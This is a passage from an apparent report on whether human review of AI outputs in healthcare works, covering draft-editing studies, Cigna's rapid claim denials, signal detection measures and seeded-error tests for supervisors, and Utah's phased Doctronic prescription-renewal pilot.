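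A clinic might instead try to save time on corrections by letting the supervisor tell the model what to change. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine ophthalmologists, who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving instructions took less effort than editing the draft directly but introduced errors, so a supervisor who works this way also has to read the new version.

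### How much editing drafts need

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural hospital system. They used 144,000 of these as training data and judged the models' draft replies on three sets of 100 to 300 messages, so the total often cited for the study is much larger than the number of messages evaluated. For each message, software compared a model's draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

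The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro when given instructions about what good replies contain. Its drafts included 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so a clinician would have had to delete the other 80%. The researchers combined the two figures into a score of 26%, which they interpret as the reduction in editing. A much smaller model they had trained on the hospital's own messages scored 25%.

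One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored only 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects what individual clinicians like to say, and a supervisor who edits until the text sounds like her own will spend time on sound drafts. If she corrects only faults, she will edit much less than these scores suggest.

Other differences matter to the patient. Without special instructions, the models asked about symptoms in about 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft said the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant, and thinking of that question takes longer than correcting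 a word.

Nobody in the study timed a doctor, and the hospital system was not using the models to answer patients, despite the article's title. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors have to edit less than 30% of it. The best models in the study would still leave doctors with about three-quarters of the editing.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

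Review times can also show that review is only nominal in a system already in use. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal documents, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The system, called PXDX, compared the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs that were not on an approved list. It was not generative AI. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

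One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, this is about 40 hours of work, or an hour every working day. By the formula, a real review at five minutes per claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, enough to occupy 42 reviewers for six hours every working day. A regulator could have worked out from the number of denials and the director's working hours alone that she was not reading the files.

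Cigna (2023) replied that PXDX uses simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", to speed up payments. It said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that denials through it make up less than 1% of the company's claims. It also said that the process doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's Payer Issues), the company added that physicians review each wrongly coded claim individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

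Most of this reply is about how little harm a wrong denial does, which is relevant because an insurer can still pay a claim it wrongly refused. But the reply does not explain how a physician can review a claim individually in 1.2 seconds. The limit of 50 hardly ensures individual review, since a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took ten seconds. Appeals were also a weak safeguard, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor who read his record ruled that the test had been necessary.

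A very short review time is strong evidence that the review is nominal, but a long one does not prove that it is careful, because a supervisor can open a message and then step away from it.

### Whether close supervision keeps people from getting help

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that having doctors review each rejection would mean hiring many more of them. An insurer could afford to hire them, but the objection to close supervision is stronger for a mental health service, which may be unable to find enough psychologists at any price.

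Suppose the anxiety clinic has four reviewers, with 24 attentive hours a day between them, and requires 90 seconds of review per message. Each patient needs 18 minutes of review a day, so the clinic can treat 80 patients and must turn away the other 220. Some of those may use an unsupervised chatbot instead, and the clinic's rule would not protect them. Opponents of California's SB 903 raised a similar concern about a "clinician bottleneck".

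The strength of the objection depends on how many people would do this. Suppose that the full review catches 80% of faulty messages and the quick one 60%. Suppose also that people who turn to an unsupervised chatbot use it as much and receive faulty messages at the same rate. These figures are invented.

- If the clinic gives all 300 patients the quick review, about 14 faulty messages a day reach them.
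- If it gives 80 patients the full review, about two reach them. If all 220 others turn to unsupervised chatbots, they receive another 26. If only a tenth of them do, they receive about three.

By this count, the full review for fewer patients is safer only if less than about 47% of those turned away use an unsupervised chatbot. The count also leaves out the benefit of treatment, which some of the 220 lose.

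The reply to this objection is that unsupervised delivery moves the risk to the recipients. All 36 of the day's faulty messages would reach patients, and someone in crisis may be the least able to recognise them. This is a good reason for a clinic not to offer an unsupervised chatbot as treatment, but a weaker reason to turn people away, because they also face risks from untreated illness or from whatever chatbot they find on their own.

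Evidence could settle much of this dispute. A clinic could ask patients on its waiting list each month whether they use a chatbot, and which one. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a chatbot with full review, the same chatbot with only an audit, or a waiting list. If the audit-only group improved much more than the waiting-list group and came to serious harm no more often than the full-review group, the access objection would hold, at least for patients like them. If the audit-only group came to more harm than the waiting-list group, the case for supervision would be much stronger.

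Such a trial would have to be large. If unsupervised use seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a group of 300 would have about a 74% chance of including no such case.

### When there are too few hours

An organisation without enough reviewers to review outputs carefully can serve fewer recipients, narrow what the tool does, review only the riskier outputs, or not deploy the tool. The table shows what each choice could look like for the clinic with four reviewers, if each review takes 90 seconds.

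| Choice | What the clinic does | Review time a day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer recipients | Reviews every message for 80 patients | 24 hours | 220 patients go without the service |
| Narrower task | Has the chatbot take three-quarters of its messages from texts approved in advance, and reviews the other 900 | 22.5 hours | Replies are less personal, and an approved text may not suit the patient |
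| Riskier outputs only | Reviews 180 flagged messages and audits a tenth of the rest | about 13 hours | Faulty messages that the filter misses reach patients |
| No deployment | Has the four psychologists treat patients themselves | None | Patients get no help between sessions |

Extra review time catches the most faults when it is spent on the riskier outputs. If the clinic raises review time from 20 to 90 seconds for all 3,600 messages, it spends 70 more hours a day and catches about seven more faulty messages, or about ten hours for each one. If it does so only for the 180 flagged messages, 25 of which are faulty, it spends three and a half more hours a day and catches five more, or 42 minutes for each one.

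Whether 42 minutes is worth spending depends on how much harm a fault does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the two in a simulation, apparently with language models as the reviewers. When the reviewers assumed that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true figure was 30%, they usually looked nothing up. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Assuming each wrong figure caused 600 minutes of trouble, the average loss was 135 minutes per draft. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if each wrong figure caused less than about 95 minutes of trouble. Time is a poor measure of harm when a patient might die, so the clinic should not use this kind of calculation to decide whether to review messages about suicide.

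The clinic should not deploy the chatbot if most of its messages could do serious harm and reviewing them carefully takes longer than treating the patients directly. The four psychologists have a combined 24 hours a day, or 168 hours a week. Leaving aside notes and missed appointments, they could see 168 patients a week for an hour each, but they could fully review the chatbot's messages for only 80.

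## Testing whether supervision catches errors

A clinic whose psychologists review its chatbot's messages will want some sign that the review works. The override rate, the share of outputs that a supervisor edits or rejects, is the easiest figure to collect, but a low rate is ambiguous. If a supervisor approves 97% of the messages, the chatbot may be so good that almost none needed changing, or she may be approving them without reading them properly.

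### Two clinics with the same override rate

The table compares two invented clinics where a supervisor has reviewed 1,000 messages. Independent experts have since checked every message, so the number of faults is known.

| | Clinic A, faulty | Clinic A, sound | Clinic B, faulty | Clinic B, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor changed or rejected | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Supervisor approved | 5 | 965 | 180 | 790 |
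| Total | 25 | 975 | 200 | 800 |

Each supervisor approved 970 messages. The supervisor in Clinic A caught 20 of 25 faulty messages, a detection rate of 80%, and the other five reached patients. The supervisor in Clinic B caught 20 of 200, or 10%, and the other 180 reached patients.

A manager who audited only the overrides would still see no difference between the clinics, because the top row is the same for both and two-thirds of the changes were justified. The clinics differ in the messages that supervisors approved. The LearnLM researchers likewise looked for factual errors only in drafts that tutors had changed, so they would have missed any errors in the drafts that tutors left alone. Agreement between doctors and software, which Utah's prescription pilots also measure, is just as ambiguous if the doctors see the software's decision first.

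The override rate can also be low because supervisors are afraid to override. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

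The clinic also needs to measure the share of sound messages that the supervisor changes needlessly, because a supervisor who rejects everything catches every fault. That share is about 1% in both clinics here. Some of these edits only waste time, but others turn a sound reply into a bad one, so the clinic should count the harmful edits separately.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

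The theory assumes that every message looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Faulty messages look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some sound ones look odd. She rejects whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion. Two numbers describe her:

- sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between how suspicious faulty and sound messages look to her on average;
- the criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects a message.

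Both follow from the two rates in the table:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(needless-change rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(needless-change rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.28 for 10%. The supervisor in Clinic A has a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of 0.7. The supervisor in Clinic B has a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of 1.8, so she is worse at recognising faults and less inclined to reject.

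Suppose Clinic B's manager tells the chatbot's supervisor to be stricter. This may lower her criterion, but it won't improve her sensitivity. To catch 80% of the faulty messages with a d′ of 1.0, she would also have to change about 45% of the sound ones, or roughly 360 messages. Patients' records, more time or training in how the chatbot fails would help her more. If her sensitivity were already high, the manager could instead stop penalising overrides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models rather than people as overseers, argues that accuracy can change because of either sensitivity or criterion, and that the two have opposite implications for design.

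The design of the tool can also shift people's decision threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers will miss such shifts if they measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI. It reports that people kept about the same threshold as without AI when a tool helped them examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which professionals' sensitivity to unfair AI recommendations seems to have been close to zero. About 1,400 professionals took part in field experiments on hiring and lending, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations from a system without that design. They did not follow the fair recommendations more often than the unfair ones, which a count of their overrides would not have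 revealed.

The formulas in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) show how the best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a fault does 50 times as much harm as changing a sound message, the supervisor should step in whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above about 2% (1 in 51). The ratio is far higher for a reply to someone who may be suicidal, so a good supervisor will make many phone calls that turn out to be unnecessary.

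### Seeded errors

To calculate a detection rate, the clinic has to know which messages are faulty. It can have experts check a large sample, or plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the messages under review.

Regulators may not require experimental evidence that supervision works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with the EU's AI Act to range from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the supervisor has been told about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. An experimenter would measure whether the supervisor detects bad outputs and overrides them correctly. Checklists are easy to complete, but a supervisor who catches no errors can still pass. Experiments need people trained in research methods, and a clinic may have to repeat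 them whenever the tool or the staff changes. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development, similarly treat human review as a control that an organisation must validate as part of the workflow.

The anxiety clinic, whose filter holds 180 messages a day for review, could run a test like this:

1. A psychologist who does not review messages chooses faults from audits and incident reports. Some should be omissions, which she can make by deleting the question about self-harm from a sound reply. A second psychologist confirms that each one really is a fault, and that the supervisor's screen contains what she would need to notice it.
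2. She also prepares sound messages in the same style. Without them, a supervisor could learn to recognise the test writer's prose instead of the faults, and the clinic could not measure needless changes on the same material.
3. The software adds about four faulty messages a day to the queue at random times, with the same layout and the same time pressure as the others. The supervisor knows that tests happen but not when.
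4. Each test message belongs to an invented patient with no phone number or address, and the delivery software blocks it whatever the supervisor decides. Staff try out this block before the first test and compare the number of messages planted with the number blocked every day. If the two differ, they stop the test and look for the missing message.
5. Someone scores a fault as caught only if the supervisor removed it, stopped the message or took the right action for the patient. Changing a word elsewhere does not count, since some physicians in Biro's simulation edited faulty drafts and left the fault in.
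6. The software tells her the result as soon as she has decided, before she can call an ambulance for a patient who does not exist. After a miss, it shows her the fault and what she could have noticed.

### Artificial bombs in passengers' bags

Airports have done something similar for decades. Screeners, who search X-ray images of baggage, hardly ever see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener raises the alarm, the system immediately tells her whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The system also tells her when she misses an artificial threat, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat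 Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

The best evidence on whether threat image projection (TIP) scores predict detection of real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial threats also found more real items. Those with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

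However, screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, less than their TIP scores suggested. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) investigated why by having 83 screeners examine 600 TIP images with and without the threat. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. This made threats slightly easier to find, but they estimated that it raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered more, as detection was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out bags with simple contents, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

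A clinic could make the same mistake by planting all its faults in short exchanges about sleep, so some test cases need long patient histories. The clinic also has to replace old cases, because supervisors may start to recognise them. The airport's detection rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had started to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

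It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Seeing more threats and getting feedback could both help, but the study had no comparison group without TIP, and training, experience or the selection of new staff could also explain the rising scores. Chatbot supervisors might benefit even less. In the clinic's filtered queue, where 25 of 180 messages are already faulty, adding four more would hardly change how often supervisors see a fault. In an unfiltered queue with 1% faults, adding another 2% would triple the rate.

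TIP also has a possible side effect. A screener who raises the alarm and learns that there is no artificial threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore also recommend covert tests, which cover the manual search too. A clinic could run a similar test by having an actor sign up as a patient and hint at suicide in a chat. This would test whether the filter holds the reply, whether the supervisor notices the hint and whether anyone phones.

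### Consent and trust

The screeners knew that TIP monitored their performance, and a clinic should likewise tell its supervisors that they are being tested. It can explain what kinds of fault it plants, roughly how often, who sees the scores and what happens after a low one, without revealing which messages are tests. If supervisors discovered a secret test, they might suspect that any strange message was another one and raise fewer genuine doubts about the chatbot. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. If the clinic tests for only one month a year, the score may not reflect how well they supervise in the other months.

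Trust also depends on what the clinic does with the results. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose TIP score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Such decisions need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 artificial threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8, which required an average of 214 artificial threats per screener.

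At four seeded errors a day, a supervisor who reviewed the clinic's whole queue would need more than 50 working days to reach 214 errors, and therapy messages may require a different number. Until the clinic has that many, it should use the results to improve the screen, the training and the time allowed, and promise in writing not to discipline anyone over the results. Supervisors who fear blame can raise their detection rate by rejecting everything doubtful, but they will then change more sound messages.

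A clinic that builds test cases from real patient conversations needs a lawful basis for using the conversations and has to remove identifying details. Using wholly invented patients avoids most of these privacy issues.

### What 30 out of 50 allows the clinic to conclude

A supervisor who catches 30 of 50 seeded errors has a detection rate of 60% in the test, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

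The result rules out both that she catches nearly every error of this kind and that she approves everything unread. She has failed if the clinic requires a detection rate of 80%, but the test is inconclusive if it requires 50%. A colleague who catches 36 of 50 may be no better than she is, because a difference of six could easily arise by chance.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
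|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. At four a day, the clinic would have 50 cases in under three working weeks, 200 in ten weeks and 500 in about six months.

The overall catch rate can hide a low rate for the faults that matter most. Suppose 12 of the 50 were replies that failed to ask about self-harm, and she caught four of those. Her rate for them is 33%, with an interval from about 14% to 61%. That interval is too wide to tell the clinic much about her true rate, but the clinic has good reason to plant more such cases and to look at how the screen presents the patient's words.

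The clinic can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real faults she missed. If she corrected 150 real faults over the same period and catches 60%, there were about 250, and she missed about 100. Using the interval from 50 cases, the number missed is between about 57 and 175. That range accounts only for chance. If the planted faults were easier to catch than real ones, as they were at the airport, she missed more than estimated.

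### Scoring messages before and after the edits

Seeded errors show whether a supervisor notices faults, but they provide little evidence about whether her ordinary edits improve the chatbot's messages. To test that, the clinic can save the original draft of every message and have other experts score both the draft and the edited version.

The experts should see the two versions in random order, without being told which is which, along with the patient's message and record. They rate the quality of each version and note separately whether it contains a serious fault. At least two experts should score each pair. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating medical AI, advises reporting how far raters agree, because scores on which experts disagree widely deserve little confidence. The sample should also include messages that the supervisor approved unchanged,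 so that the experts can find faults she missed. If two experts each score 200 pairs at 90 seconds a version, the work takes 20 hours.

Suppose the messages' average score is the same before and after the supervisor edits them. The drafts may have been so good that there was little to improve, or the supervisor may have changed only wording that she disliked. She may also have improved some messages and made others worse. If 15 of 100 edited messages became better, 15 became worse by the same amount and 70 stayed the same, the average change is zero. The clinic can still gain a lot by finding out how the good edits differ from the bad ones.

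Even if the edits turn out to be mostly a matter of taste, the clinic should not stop the review on this evidence alone, because a sample of 200 messages may contain no severe faults. If one message in 1,000 has a severe fault, the chance that the sample contains none is about 82%.

### When the tool is better than the expert

Some critics argue that supervision makes outputs worse. If the chatbot writes better replies than the psychologist, she will on average lower their quality when she overrides it. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as a flawed assumption about oversight. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it "an impossible task" to monitor an automatic system that does the job better than its operator.

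*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They did worse at making decisions than at creating content. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, though, and on average people did better with AI than without it.

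Newer results with language models follow the same pattern. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it but slightly lower than the model alone. In the g-AMIE study, reviewers' edits made the system's diagnoses worse more often than better. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and a stronger model presumably leaves an expert less to improve. Sterz and colleagues also cite research in which people working with a system were more accurate on certain tasks when they could choose only from the answers it proposed.

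The main reply is that raising average quality and preventing rare severe faults are different aims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish several ways oversight can be effective. One is error detection, in which the overseer finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. A more demanding one is synergy, in which the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for synergy, but a clinic may need only error detection.

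Supervision can lower the average quality score of messages while making patients safer. Suppose experts score 1,000 messages from 0 to 100. A supervisor makes fussy edits to 150 sound messages, lowering each score by one point. She also replaces a message that encourages self-harm, raising its score from 0 to 90. The total falls by 60 points and the average by 0.06, although she may have saved a life. This can happen because the scale limits each message's effect on the total to 100 points, however much harm the message would do.

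A supervisor does not have to write better replies than the chatbot to catch its errors. If she knows from the record that a patient has had an eating disorder, she can stop a message that praises him for skipping lunch.

But this reply works only if supervisors catch the severe errors, and the evidence on that is poor. Biro's physicians missed most of the planted errors, including dangerous ones. Supervisors' edits can also introduce severe errors, and the clinic has to subtract these from the ones supervisors prevent. If a supervisor catches most of the severe planted errors but her edits lower the average score, the clinic could let her stop a message or phone the patient, but require her to name an error before rewriting anything. If her edits lower the score and she also misses most of the severe errors, the objection is right about that clinic's review, and its psychologists could spend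 those hours treating patients without making them less safe.

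## Reducing, restoring and ending supervision

A clinic whose tests go well may want its supervisors to review fewer of the chatbot's messages. Utah is trying to reduce review in stages for prescriptions rather than therapy. In a pilot separate from its law on mental health chatbots, the state lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions, and it plans to reduce physicians' review if the results are good.

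### The terms of the Doctronic pilot

The pilot became public in January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The system also checks a national record of her prescriptions. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers her to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

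The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and medicines for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, wrote in a memorandum of 6 May that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because in the same memorandum the Office proposed requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and a blood test around the first renewal of the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were already on the list. The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, although clinical experts had checked the list before launch.

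The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases. Although it is headed "Draft", the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
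| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press reports differ from the agreement on two of these points. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total. The list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The agreement's terms apply unless the Office has amended the plan in writing.

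The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. State officials must therefore judge whether the results are good enough, and outsiders have no preset figure against which to check that judgement.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as missing laboratory work. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. Reports use both 91% and 97% as the physicians' rate of agreement.

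| Outcome | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | about 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | about 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | about 2 |
| AI referred the case and the physician agreed | about 19 |
| AI referred the case and the physician found this too cautious | about 9 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 approvals, they might have questioned some of them. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, they would both approve only 83% of them.

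The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they had the same conflict of interest as any vendor's reviewers. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have had trouble noticing questions it had failed to ask. Even without these problems, a high agreement rate would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. If the sample had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither physician would have agreed with. The 95% confidence interval for the share of recommended renewals that neither physician agreed with would be roughly 1% to 6%.

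Disagreement does not mean that a patient was in danger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in the early disagreements as none, minor, or minor to moderate, although the company was rating its own cases. After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident.

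The state had also cited agreement of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine for years, so that result could not justify skipping phase 1.

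### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The letter names 11 of the board's 14 members. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a physician has to look for side effects and new interactions, adjust doses and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

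The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that they receive monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot.

This is a reasonable answer for phase 1 if the physicians' review works, but nobody had tested that review with known errors. It does not work for the later phases, when patients may take the medicine before a physician sees the decision, or without one ever seeing it.

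The Office's stronger argument, made in its memorandum of 6 May, is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implied in its letter. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The Office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist meets the patient in person and may remember her, while the AI communicates by text message. A full medical record also matters most in long-term treatment, and Doctronic may not have one.

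The Office considered making access to the record compulsory but decided against it, partly because roughly a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. One reason it gave was that the list already excluded the drugs for which the record would matter most, but this reason is weak for the drugs the Office wanted to make conditional on laboratory results.

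Independent physicians could help narrow the dispute by reviewing a few hundred ordinary renewals alongside a few hundred of Doctronic's, without knowing which were which, and comparing the fault rates. Agreement with Doctronic's physicians does not show how those rates compare.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, reported that there were no plans for an independent evaluation of the pilot. The State of Utah has since started one. Its slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of the reported data, changes to the liability terms, and the removal of one drug. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

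According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after it began. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal. The agreement lasts 12 months from its signing, so it would end in late October 2026 unless the state grants the one extension the agreement allows.

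### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose the physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious fault. The true rate of serious faults may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no fault in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only a third, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did on average, the limit is three times as high.

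| Cases reviewed without a serious fault | Highest fault rate still possible | The same if reviewers notice a third of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% |

After 250 clean cases, Utah could therefore not exclude a rate of 120 serious faults in every 10,000 renewals. The real rate may be far lower, but this upper limit matters when someone decides whether to stop requiring a physician's approval. A single serious fault among the 250 would raise the limit to about 190 in 10,000.

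The calculation also treats all renewals as alike. Suppose 4% of the first 250 patients, or ten people, take a drug that prevents clots. If all ten renewals are sound, the fault rate for such drugs could still be as high as about 26%. (The shortcut of 3 ÷ n is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full formula.) An average over 190 drugs can hide a dangerous one, so an organisation should reduce review separately for each group of similar outputs. The risky groups will then rightly take longest to qualify for reduced review.

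Several renewals for one patient involve the same medical history, so they add less evidence than the same number of renewals for different patients. Doctronic reports that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Counting patients, as the agreement does, is therefore better than counting prescriptions.

The hypothetical anxiety clinic is an extreme case of this problem. Supervisors who reviewed every message would get through more than 6,000 in under two days, but those messages go to only 300 patients. However many messages they review, they can't rule out a kind of fault that harms one patient in 100. They also can't learn in two days whether months of slightly bad advice make patients worse.

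### Rare faults in a 10% sample

In phase 3, physicians would check at most 10% of renewals. Consider a fault that occurs once in 2,000 renewals, such as missing an interaction between two rarely combined drugs. A physician would see it about once in every 20,000 renewals, and by then about ten patients would have received a faulty renewal. The system would have to process about 60,000 renewals, about 30 of them faulty, for a 95% chance of sampling at least one faulty renewal. With a 5% sample, it would have to process twice as many. These figures assume that the physician recognises the fault when she sees it.

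Random sampling is much better at detecting an increase in a common fault. Suppose physicians sample 1,000 renewals a month and have usually found three faults. They would find eight or more by chance in only about one month in 80, so eight is a sensible threshold for investigating.

An organisation can catch more rare, serious faults for the same amount of work by reviewing a larger share of the cases where faults would do the most harm. If 400 of 10,000 renewals are for drugs that prevent clots, a 10% random sample of 1,000 renewals would include about 40 of them. Physicians could instead review all 400 and a random 600 of the others. If a fault affects only drugs that prevent clots, they would then see every case instead of about one in ten. They would review about 6% of the other renewals instead of 10%, which is acceptable if faults there do less harm.

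Utah has other sources of information. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. Patients can ask for a human review and complain to the state. The agreement also provides for a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI refers to physicians. These sources can reveal faults that a sample would miss, but a pharmacist may not know that a patient's kidney function has declined, and a patient who feels well has no reason to complain.

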